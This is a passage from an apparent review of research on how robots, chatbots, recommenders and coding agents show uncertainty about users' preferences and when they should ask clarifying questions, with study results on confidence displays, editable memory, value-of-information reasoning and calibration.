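| Movement only | People watched the arm | No signal |
| Screen | Spheres around a simulated arm | Green if confident, red if not |
| Headset and wristband | Markers over the real workspace | The wristband squeezed near an uncertain waypoint |

The software estimated the robot's confidence using several neural networks, which started from different random settings and learned from the same corrections. It averaged their predictions to get the next waypoint, and treated the robot as unsure if the predictions varied by more than a set amount. The average can hide what the networks disagree about. If half of them predicted a waypoint at the left-hand leg and half at the right-hand one, the display would show a red sphere somewhere between the two. The networks could also all make the same mistake, and the display would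 then show a green sphere.

With either display, people always corrected the part of the task that the robot was attempting. Without one, they misread its intention 35% of the time. In one case the robot was reaching for the leg on the far left, and the person, trying to correct it, moved it to the leg on the far right. The robot's final errors were also smaller with a display, and smallest with the headset and wristband. All of these differences in error are statistically significant.

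This is good evidence that people teach better when they can see what a robot is trying to do, but weaker evidence that seeing its uncertainty helps. People could get a perfect score for following the robot's intention while correcting green waypoints as readily as red ones, and the study did not measure how many corrections went to each color. It also did not test a display of waypoints without the robot's confidence, so the whole benefit may have come from the waypoints.

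With both displays, people found it easier to tell what the robot was still unsure about. They did not report adapting their teaching more in one condition than another, though their answers to the two questions about this were inconsistent. They liked the screen best overall, even though errors were lower with the headset, which several found heavy and uncomfortable.

### Scouts that explain their priorities

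*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which robots have to learn a person's priorities. A human commander and three robot scouts look for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. They have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The commander's screen shows how much each goal matters, in percentages that add up to 100. The scouts don't have these figures and start with an estimate of 25% for each goal. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

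The scouts' software learns from these answers with a version of the noisy-choice model. Suppose a route would gain 1 point for time and lose 1 for exploration, and each has a weight of 25%. The gain and loss cancel out, so the software predicts a 50% chance that the commander will accept. If the commander accepts, the software moves weight from exploration to time. It moves more weight when it had assigned the answer a lower probability. With a step size of 0.2, time rises to 35% and exploration falls to 15%. A second acceptance moves them to about 44% and 6%.

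The software then adjusts its estimate again, on the assumption that the commander is trying to teach it. Three yes-or-no answers can be combined in eight ways. The software favours priorities under which the combination it received would have improved its estimate more than any of the other seven.

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to see different amounts of explanation, and analysed 45 people in each group.

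| Group | What people read about each route | Scouts' agreement with the true priorities | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | Which scout proposed it | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | Its main benefit, such as saving time | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Its benefits and costs, and how the scouts' priorities were changing | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

The measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, compares how two rankings order each pair of goals. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Ignoring ties, the scouts put about 60% of the pairs in the right order when people saw only proposals, 70% with brief explanations and 75% with full ones. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

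The software learned in the same way in all three groups, so the improvement came from the commanders' answers. This makes the cause clearer than in the first study by Merker and colleagues, where the learning rule changed along with the instruction. The evidence is still imperfect, because Yuan and colleagues removed 13 outlying participants before the analysis, seven of them from the full-explanation group.

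Every two rounds, people also set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current priorities were. The scouts did not use these answers. People who saw only proposals were no more accurate at the end of the game than at the start. Those who saw brief explanations improved, and those who saw full explanations ended up significantly more accurate than either other group.

Full explanations gave people a more accurate mental model of the scouts than brief ones did, and took ten minutes longer, but the scouts learned about equally well from both groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may not have had enough attention for the extra detail, or may not have been able to use it because they could give only eight possible answers. For example, a commander who noticed that the scouts undervalued exploration could not directly raise the percentage they assigned to it.

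The explanations also didn't show how certain the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities was, because the software kept only the average of its belief and not the spread. At the start of the game, an estimate of 25% for each goal reflected no evidence. Later, the same figures could have reflected good evidence that the four priorities were equal. A commander could not have told these two cases apart from the estimate alone.

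### A dashboard for a chatbot

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a dashboard that sits beside a chat window and shows the chatbot's internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These attributes are not preferences, but they affect the advice the chatbot gives. The dashboard also gives users a confidence level and a direct way to change the estimate, both of which the scouts' commanders lacked.

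The chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 2, does not report these estimates itself. The researchers read them from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

1. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which a made-up user had a known attribute, such as a college education.
2. They gave each conversation to the chatbot and added an unfinished sentence about the user's age, gender, education or status.
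3. They recorded the 5,120 activations in one layer of the network at the last word of that sentence.
4. They trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

The conversion is the same as in the noisy-choice model, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 1.4 gives about 80%. Each category has its own probe, so the figures for "male" and "female" need not add up to 100%. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on synthetic conversations they had not been trained on.

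The dashboard shows "unknown" until the conversation provides enough evidence, then shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage. A menu shows the other categories, and users can pin a category at 100% or 0%. A second set of probes supplies a direction for each category, and the software shifts the chatbot's activations in that direction while it writes its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions per attribute, comparing answers under opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings for 93% to 100% of the questions. Among the worrying effects, the chatbot stated that there were no direct flights to Hawaii after the researchers set the user's status to low, although it had suggested some before.

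Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, then asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not check that estimate. These figures measure accuracy, not calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A probe trained on invented users may be too confident about real ones.

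The display helped people find errors that mattered. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and could see that the chatbot had classified him as female. People valued the controls most when the estimate was wrong, and rated their wish to use them at 6.0 out of 7. They also used the controls for more than correcting the estimate. Nearly half found biased behaviour, often by trying out other people's settings. One woman got better answers by setting her gender to male, and was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile."

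One user got worse advice when her entry on the dashboard was accurate than when it was inaccurate. She wanted detailed answers, but the dashboard had no entry for that. A display of attributes lets people correct the system's estimate of who they are, but they may still have to misdescribe themselves to get what they want.

### Confidence in recommendations

Recommender systems do estimate preferences, and researchers were testing confidence displays for them two decades before the chatbot dashboard. A predicted rating is separate from the confidence in it. A system can predict with near certainty that someone will give one film three stars, but predict five stars for another film with little confidence because it has only a few ratings to go on.

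McNee, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems*, added a confidence display to a recommender that worked by comparing users' ratings. Even minimal training helped people use the display. Novices were less likely than experienced users to notice, understand or use it, which is a problem because a recommender usually has the least information about its newest users. However, trained experienced users became much less satisfied with the whole system, perhaps because the display drew their attention to how uncertain its recommendations were. *Investigating confidence displays for top-N recommendations* compared several kinds of display and found that some were easier to understand and that most people preferred those.

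These findings concern how people use recommendations. They don't show whether people correct a system when they see that it is unsure about their taste.

### Preferences in editable sentences

More recent work lets people directly edit the preferences a system infers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had people make 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. A language model had produced reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten features, such as emotional depth and humour for films. After each choice, the software suggested a preference that the choice implied, for example that the person loves emotional depth. In one condition people affirmed or removed each suggestion, and in another they could change its level on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

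The researchers then compared predictions that used this feedback with predictions from the choices alone. They also asked people which of the two resulting profiles described them better. In the last column, a positive number favours the profile that used feedback.

| Choices | Type of feedback | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Preference for the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
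| Moral dilemmas | Change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Every result except the −0.7 is statistically significant. Each row covers about 150 people, which makes this some of the largest evidence on editable preferences. Feedback helped most after the first few choices, when the software had little other information. For films, people clearly preferred the profile built from affirmed suggestions although it predicted their choices no better, so whether people like a profile is evidently a poor test of its accuracy.

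The panel lists the three features on which the two options differ most, relative to each feature's range, and pre-selects a level based on the size of the difference. It does not show uncertainty, because these need not be the features for which the software's estimates are least certain. If someone picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, the panel may suggest that they love emotional depth, even if they chose the film for its cast. It may suggest the same thing after ten choices have already established whether they do.

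The gains also don't show how much people corrected. Even if someone left every suggestion unchanged, the software would still average the suggested levels and pull its estimate towards them, so part of the improvement could come from this averaging. To measure how well people chose which entries to correct, a study would have to compare the entries they changed with the ones that were wrong.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that watches a person's screen, writes statements about the person's activities, knowledge and preferences, and gives each statement a confidence score. After a wedding invitation appears, it might state that the user is invited, with a confidence of 1.0, and that they need to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. The software revises its statements as new evidence arrives, and the user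 can edit, delete or add statements on a memory page.

Eighteen people judged the statements that the software had derived from their email. On average 76% were accurate, and all of those with the highest confidence were, so checking only the less confident statements would have been enough to catch every error. The confidence scores are therefore a promising guide to what needs correcting, though rating statements on request is different from finding and fixing errors in daily use.

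Users can also give the assistant's suggestions a thumbs up or down, which the software treats as one more observation alongside the screenshots. If someone rejects a suggestion to rent a suit, the software has to infer whether they already own one, dislike the shop or can't afford the rental. Editing the statement about the suit is more precise, but the user has to open the memory page and find the statement.

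### Memory in everyday assistants

Commercial assistants now also keep editable records of their users. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT's memory stores both what people ask it to remember and what it infers from conversation, and users can review, update or delete the entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that users had asked for fewer than 5% of them, so people who never review their entries may not know what has been stored.

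According to *Promptile* (2026), assistants typically present memory as stored facts, summaries or retrieved conversations. In such a list, "prefers short answers" can look the same whether the person has said so many times or was once in a hurry. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes showing each inference beside the excerpts that led to it, which requires no confidence percentages. A user could then see that the system had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom they mentioned once. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help people find poorly supported entries.

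People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked to be told which memory the assistant had replaced and to be warned when entries conflict. Such a warning would point to one kind of uncertainty, since two conflicting entries can't both be current. Managing information that the assistant had inferred was among the interviewees' hardest problems.

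Seeing a profile can also prompt people to supply what their behaviour left out. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) used three people's interactions with a system to estimate how much they liked it to ask them things, then showed them the resulting profiles. All three broadly agreed with their profiles. One had acted on only about half of the prompts she saw, but said she found it reassuring to have them there. Software that learned only from her clicks could have inferred that she wanted fewer prompts.

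Not every edit to an assistant's memory corrects a mistake. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reports people's reactions to inferences an assistant had drawn about them. Twenty-two inferences made people uncomfortable because they were wrong, and another 15 did so because they were accurate but exposed something people did not want the assistant to bring up. Someone may delete an accurate entry so that the assistant won't bring it up. A count of edits would therefore overstate how often people fix mistakes, and software that treated every deletion as evidence of an error would mark some accurate entries as wrong.

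*HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems on 100 requests to delete information and 164 to change it. In 320 scenarios, it also asked the systems what they remembered about a topic and checked whether they gave a complete answer, identified the source of each memory and indicated whether it was still current. The paper concludes that memory systems need to handle edits and deletions more reliably, and that people should be able to change individual entries themselves instead of relying on the assistant.

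## Language-model assistants that ask before they answer or act

Few people will read through a list of stored preferences before each request. An assistant can instead ask about a preference it is unsure of when it matters. If someone wants a hotel near a conference, it might ask whether they mind a room facing the street. Like the sentence from the coffee-carrying robot arm, the question states what the assistant is unsure about, so the person doesn't have to work it out. The assistant still has to judge when a question is worth the person's time.

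### Repairing the part that failed

People ask each other such questions constantly. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. Her echo shows Alan that she followed the start of his question but is unsure of the end, which he can then confirm with one word. This is part of grounding, the process that Hough and Schlangen borrowed for their robot arm. According to Clark and Brennan, people only need to understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

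Listeners also signal that they understand, by nodding, saying "uh huh" or giving a reply that fits. Speakers look for this evidence because, if they only watched for complaints, they would often assume that a listener had understood when they hadn't. When an assistant starts work without saying anything, its user has little evidence of whether it understood the request or filled a gap with a guess.

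Grounding also helps explain why people send assistants such short requests. According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation try to minimise the total work for both sides, and it often takes less work to say something rough and let the listener ask about it than to plan a perfect sentence. By this standard, a two-line request is efficient if the assistant asks about whatever is missing.

The form of the query affects what the speaker does next. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* sorts verbal queries by the reply they call for.

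| Query | Example | Reply it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeating the whole thing, or sometimes explaining it |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Clarifying that one part |
| Restricted offer | "You mean John?" | Yes or no |

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) compared 12 languages from eight families. They found that listeners signal trouble and speakers repair it in all 12.

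Speech software has mostly relied on open requests such as "please repeat". In *Towards Natural Clarification Questions in Dialogue Systems*, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg wanted it to ask about the specific part it was unsure of. If someone asks when the problems with power started and the software misses the word "power", it would ask "The problem with what?", and the person would need to say only one word. In a study by Purver that they cite, 88% of people's clarification questions repeated part of what the speaker had said. But Stoyanchev and colleagues had people rate the software's questions, not answer them, so their experiment doesn't show that people give shorter or more targeted replies. The software must also identify the part it is unsure of before it can ask about it, which "please repeat" doesn't require.

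People, too, often carry on without asking for clarification. In *Clarification Questions with Feedback*, Stoyanchev, Liu and Hirschberg showed people sentences with words missing, and participants chose to carry on in over 60% of cases.

### When a question pays

It is often sensible for an assistant to act without asking. Suppose a right booking is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question takes time and attention worth 1. If the answer always shows which booking is right, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. By booking at once, an assistant can expect 7 if it is 70% sure, so it should ask, and 9.5 if it is 95% sure, so it should book. Asking first and booking at once are equally good when it is 90% sure.

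Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer the "value of information." Here it is 3 points when the assistant is 70% sure and half a point when it is 95% sure, and the assistant should ask only if this value exceeds the points lost by asking. If people gave the wrong answer one time in ten, asking would be worth only 8 points, and the assistant should book once it was more than 80% sure.

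The calculation changes again if the user can undo a mistake. In the last column below, the user can correct a wrong booking at a cost of 2.

| How sure the assistant is | Ask first | Book, with no way to correct it | Book, and correct it if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 9 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |

When mistakes are easy to correct, the assistant should ask only if it is less than 50% sure. This assumes that the user notices mistakes and fixes them, which participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not always do.

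The value of information also differs from information gain, which measures how much uncertainty an answer removes but not whether that uncertainty matters. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure of the date and has no idea whether the user wants a high floor or a low one. Asking about the floor would provide 1 bit of information and asking about the date 0.72 bits. But if a wrong date loses the user 10 points and a wrong floor loses 1, asking about the date is worth 2 points and asking about the floor half a point. If each question takes away 1 point, only the date is worth asking about.

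### Trying out the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this calculation into a procedure for language models, which they call REVOIR. At each turn it works as follows:

1. The model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. These scores serve as its belief.
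2. It drafts a response and rates it against each possibility. The average rating, weighted by the belief, estimates what acting now is worth.
3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it picks a possibility from its belief, simulates how a user with that wish would answer, revises the belief, and rates the response it would then give.
4. It subtracts the cost of each message and asks its best question only if that is worth more than acting.

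REVOIR rates responses, so it doesn't have to identify what the user meant. Someone who asks when *The Lion King* came out could mean the 1994 film or the 2019 remake. The assistant could ask which one, but a reply with both dates answers the question either way. If the user can correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR also simulates the correction and counts its benefit in favour of acting now.

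Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. REVOIR gave more accurate final answers than ordinary prompting. Two other versions, one that maximised information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, came close to REVOIR's accuracy. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, however, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

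In tests with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared conversations in which the simulated user could and couldn't correct an answer. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections only with REVOIR. The other methods asked more questions, even though the user could fix mistakes. Letting a model reason for longer didn't replace REVOIR's calculation. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. The researchers think it spent the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether it needed more information.

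The second benchmark, ADAPT, is closer to preference learning. An assistant prepares meals in a text simulation of a house for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and is scored on the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. With no examples to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. Given descriptions of other users, it satisfied 56.0%. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

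The 6.5-point gain from those descriptions probably comes more from better guesses about what people tend to want than from better questions. It could disappear for someone with unusual tastes, who may care about features that most people ignore, like those that Merker and colleagues' robot ruled out based on a language model's common sense.

These experiments give little evidence about how much a question bothers a user. In the main comparison on factual questions, the assistant could write up to 100 words and the user up to 50 without penalty. In the household test, each question carried a penalty of 0.0005 on a scale where 1 means every preference is met. REVOIR asked few questions there mainly because it predicted that the answers wouldn't help.

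### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

REVOIR calls a language model many times per turn. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, proposes a method that takes much less computation because it needs only a longer prompt. Prompts that ask a model for its confidence usually have it state one figure for each step. For a shopping assistant, a low figure could mean that the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, so the assistant should look more carefully, or that the user never named a size, so it should ask.

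Matsnev's prompt separates uncertainty about the request from uncertainty about the action. Before choosing an action, the model rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means that only one reading is possible, 0.5 that the user has left at least one detail open and probably cares about it, and 1 that critical details are missing. The model also explains its rating in words. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification. Otherwise it acts and states how confident it is that the action will bring it closer to finishing the task. Both ratings stay in its history for later steps.

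To test this, Matsnev took tasks from an online-shopping benchmark and a household benchmark and made half of them incomplete. A request for a black leather bag might lose its colour and material, and an instruction to put a mug on the desk might become "put a mug somewhere". Five language models attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each method. The main score, F1, combines the share of incomplete requests that led to a question with the share of questions that were needed, up to a maximum of 1.

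On the household tasks, the method averaged 0.68. The reported gains imply about 0.50 for a prompt with a single confidence figure that the model could look back on, and 0.39 for one without that history. On the shopping tasks, the method averaged 0.46, again ahead of both alternatives. But half the requests were incomplete, so an assistant that always asked would score 0.67. The method therefore barely beats constant questioning on the household tasks and does worse on the shopping tasks, where its decisions to ask or act were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

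Missing details are probably easier to spot in the household benchmark than in the shopping one. "Put a mug somewhere" is visibly incomplete, while a request for a bag under $50 seems complete if the person doesn't mind what colour it is. GPT-5.1 caught 48% of the incomplete household requests but only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping ones. Silence about a feature is ambiguous here, as it was in the coffee-carrying demonstrations.

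The test also doesn't show whether the assistants asked about the right thing. They asked for clarification through a single fixed command, and the software then supplied the whole original instruction, so the score measures the decision to ask but not the wording of a question or a person's answer to it.

Matsnev found that assistants completed slightly fewer tasks with the split ratings. Averaged over five benchmarks and five models, the completion rate was 27.0% with the split ratings, 27.8% with a single remembered figure and 28.6% with a single figure they couldn't look back on. With about 2,500 attempts per method, differences this small could be due to chance. In some failed attempts, the model had reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and hardly at all about what to do.

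### How far to trust a stated percentage

Any rule for when to ask relies on the assistant's confidence being about right. The usual measure of calibration groups tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups. If an assistant says it is 90% sure on each of 100 tasks and succeeds at 50, the gap for that group is 0.40.

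For GPT-5.1, Matsnev measured average gaps of 0.24 to 0.66 across the three methods and five benchmarks, and the model was overconfident in every case. In the booking example, an assistant that said 95% with a gap of 0.24 would be right 71% of the time. It would book at once and earn 7.1 on average, while asking first would earn 9. Subtracting a fixed amount from its confidence would not solve this, because the gap varies so much between kinds of task.

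Overconfident figures can still be useful if they are higher for successes than for failures. On the household tasks, a score that combined GPT-5.1's confidence over all the steps separated successes from failures mostly because it reflected the length of the attempt, and longer attempts fail more often. The chance that a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one was 90% to 96%, depending on the method, and it was still 92% to 94% when Matsnev replaced the confidence figures with random numbers.

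The same rating of how incomplete a request is can also mean different things for different models. Raising the threshold for asking a question from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 caught from 48% to 4%. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp caught 93% at the lower threshold and 98% at the higher one. A designer who switches models would have to set the threshold again.

Most of this evidence concerns success at tasks, not knowledge of what someone wants. Results were more encouraging for the confidence scores that Shaikh and colleagues' software gave to its statements about users, but the test was small. GPT-5.1 is also no longer recent, and newer models may be better calibrated.

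### Asking too little and too much

Some assistants act on a doubtful preference even when they could recognise that asking would be better. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they like savoury food and later mentions exploring local bakeries. The researchers had people read 500 such conversations in five languages and choose the reply they preferred, with three people judging each conversation.

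| Assistant's reply | The preference is well established | The preference has become uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% |
| Changes to a new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% |

Most people want an assistant to do something about its uncertainty, but they disagree on what. Offering options, a hedged action, was about as popular as either kind of question. However, participants were judging other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions themselves, which may have made questions look more attractive than they would be in use.

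Eight language models replied to simulated users. When a preference was uncertain, 59% of their replies mainly acted on it anyway. The models picked a reply with a suitable approach 82% of the time when choosing from four written replies, but the replies they wrote themselves took a suitable approach 37% of the time. Telling the models about the user's preferences or explaining the different approaches did not reliably close this gap, but training them to match people's choices helped.

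Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found the opposite fault. Their rule is to act if one option suits every preference the user might have, and to ask only if no such option exists. If the same flat is best whether the group cares more about rent or travel time, the assistant doesn't need to know which. The tasks were logic problems whose answers a program could check, with no human participants. GPT-6-Astra made 303 of its 321 errors in cases where it could have acted, and Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors in such cases.

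The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the instructions for the logic problems listed asking as a permitted response, whereas the simulated users in the other study were simply chatting. The wording of the instructions matters even within one benchmark. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what each response had to contain, the share of matched problems in which GPT-6-Astra both asked when it should and acted when it should rose from 77% to 98%. How readily a model asks therefore depends partly on how designers set it up.

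Unnecessary questions can also interfere with the task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to suggest questions for assistants to ask when handling shop and airline requests. They rewarded the model when the user's answer made the user's true goal seem more probable. Across five assistants, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%. As Deng and colleagues made an assistant ask more questions, its success rate rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

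One of the assistants was also tested with the user's complete wishes given at the start. It succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 15.4% when the request was vague and 17.8% when it could ask questions. Asking questions helped nearly as much as having the complete wishes, but most failures had causes other than vagueness.

Disagreement between models is another sign that a request needs clarifying. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers fall into many groups, the request probably leaves something open. The best clarifying question is the one whose simulated answer brings the models closest to agreement. But models can agree because they share a default assumption, so the system also has a model judge whether the request is missing something.

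### What people do when an assistant asks

Nearly all of these assistants got their answers from software.

| Study | Who answered the assistant | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | A language model | From a hidden wish, sometimes with corrections |
| Matsnev | The test software | By supplying the complete instruction |
| Dey and colleagues | A language model | As a character with changing preferences |
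| Deng and colleagues | A language model | In training, only if the question was specific and relevant |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model | With a simulated answer to each possible question |

A simulated user's behaviour affects what an assistant learns. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user strict because a more generous one would let the assistant earn rewards for vague questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The comparison is a useful check on the simulator's judgement, but it doesn't show whether people would read a question, find it annoying or give up halfway.

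In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and two colleagues had a language model interview people on subjects including which articles they would like to read and a moral question. The model then predicted their judgements of new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people had written or examples they had labelled. People also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

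Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant on simulated users and then tested it on real ones. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. With the same number of questions, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

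For the test, 76 people each saw six photographs and asked for images to match them. They could answer up to 15 questions per photograph and stop whenever they liked. They used the trained assistant for half of the photographs and an untrained version for the rest.

| Average for each photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
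| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the original | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are small on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, but they were about twice as large with the trained assistant. Its advantage was clear when people answered three to five questions and undetectable when they answered one or none, which is consistent with the answers causing it. People could see the photograph throughout, yet they left out details that they gave only when asked. The study did not count how many answers added new information, so it measures only indirectly how well the questions targeted missing details.

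People had no less to read, even though the trained assistant asked fewer questions. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. Training had limited the number of questions but not their length, so the assistant may have learned to fit more into each one. People still finished sooner, but the researchers did not measure how demanding the work felt.

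The simulated users who lost patience did so at random, whatever the assistant had asked, whereas real people stopped earlier with the better assistant. Pranav and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and propose building this into future simulations. An assistant trained to hurry for randomly impatient users did no better with them than one trained on patient users.

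As in most of the robot studies, the researchers had assigned the goal. The photograph contained the answer to almost every question. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card has nothing to check against, and may not have decided what the picture should show.

### Questions that shape the answer

Alan knows what he said when Barbara asks "have a car?", but a user may never have thought about whether a hotel room should be quiet until an assistant asks. The user may say yes because quiet sounds better than noise. The question has then helped create the preference it was meant to discover, and the assistant may act on it by booking a quiet room an hour from the conference.

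Psychologists have evidence that people construct some preferences when asked about them. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a poor chance of a large win, but asked a higher price to sell the second. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on how the experimenters asked. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported an experiment in which students first considered buying wine or a keyboard at a price set by the last digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits then bid more. Later replications found weaker effects. Some preferences aren't constructed this way. For example, someone with a nut allergy will give the same answer however the assistant asks.

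None of the 2026 experiments could have detected this effect, because the researchers or another model had written the simulated users' wishes in advance, and the people in the image study had a photograph to match. The 2023 interviews dealt with people's own views, but a consideration that someone "hadn't thought of" could be one they were glad to be reminded of or one the interviewer put in their head. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly vary the wording between people and check later whether they still agreed with their answers.

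One remedy is to ask open questions, such as "What matters to you in a room?", instead of leading ones, such as "You'd like somewhere quiet, wouldn't you?" Open questions take more work to answer, however. In the image study, the trained assistant seems to have asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and its users wrote longer replies. An open question also directs attention if it names a subject. Asking how someone feels about noise makes noise seem important, and they may give it more weight than they would have unprompted. The robot similarly gave the laptop too much weight, and the other features too little, after a run of answers about the laptop.

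Another remedy is to offer several options, such as a quiet room far out, a noisy one next door and something in between. Unlike a question about noise alone, this shows the user what they would give up. But the options offered also influence what the user chooses. Simonson found in 1989 that consumers tend to choose an option more often when it is the middle one of the set. An assistant could reduce this effect by varying the options and making "I don't mind" an easy reply.

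Both remedies make steering less likely but don't rule it out. A preference that someone volunteers is better evidence than a yes to a leading question. If the assistant stores the question alongside the answer, it can treat a preference that came from a leading question as provisional and check it again before the next booking.

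## Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task, can build hours of work on a wrong guess before anyone notices. By contrast, someone whose assistant books the wrong hotel room can usually see the mistake at once. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

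Requests to these agents have gaps even when people write them carefully. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 coding tasks whose writers had drafted the instructions from scratch and reviewed them, and found that 29 left at least one requirement open. In two of these, every solution it checked passed the official tests, even though none followed the interpretation of the request used in the task writers' own solution.

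### A question, a plan or a stated assumption

Suppose a developer asks an agent to let customers delete their accounts. The agent can find out from the code where the company stores customer data. But only the developer can say whether to erase the data at once or keep it for 30 days in case customers change their minds. An agent that is unsure about this has three ways to show it:

- It can stop and ask, offering both options.
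- It can write a plan that includes "erase all customer data immediately" and wait for approval before changing any code.
- It can pick an option, finish the work and state in its final report that it assumed immediate erasure.

A question lets the developer settle one choice in a few seconds, before the agent builds on it. A plan lets them correct anything written in it, including decisions the agent made without considering an alternative. But a plan may not show which decisions the agent was unsure about, and the agent may have written it only because the settings require one. A stated assumption doesn't interrupt the developer, but they read it after the work is done, when changing course may mean rewriting much of the code. The agent can ask a question or state an assumption only if it notices that it has a choice to make.

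Permission requests look like clarifying questions but don't signal doubt about what the user wants. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Claude Code needs permission to run commands or edit files unless the user turns on automatic approval. The type of action triggers these requests, however sure the agent is.

### Removing details from real tasks

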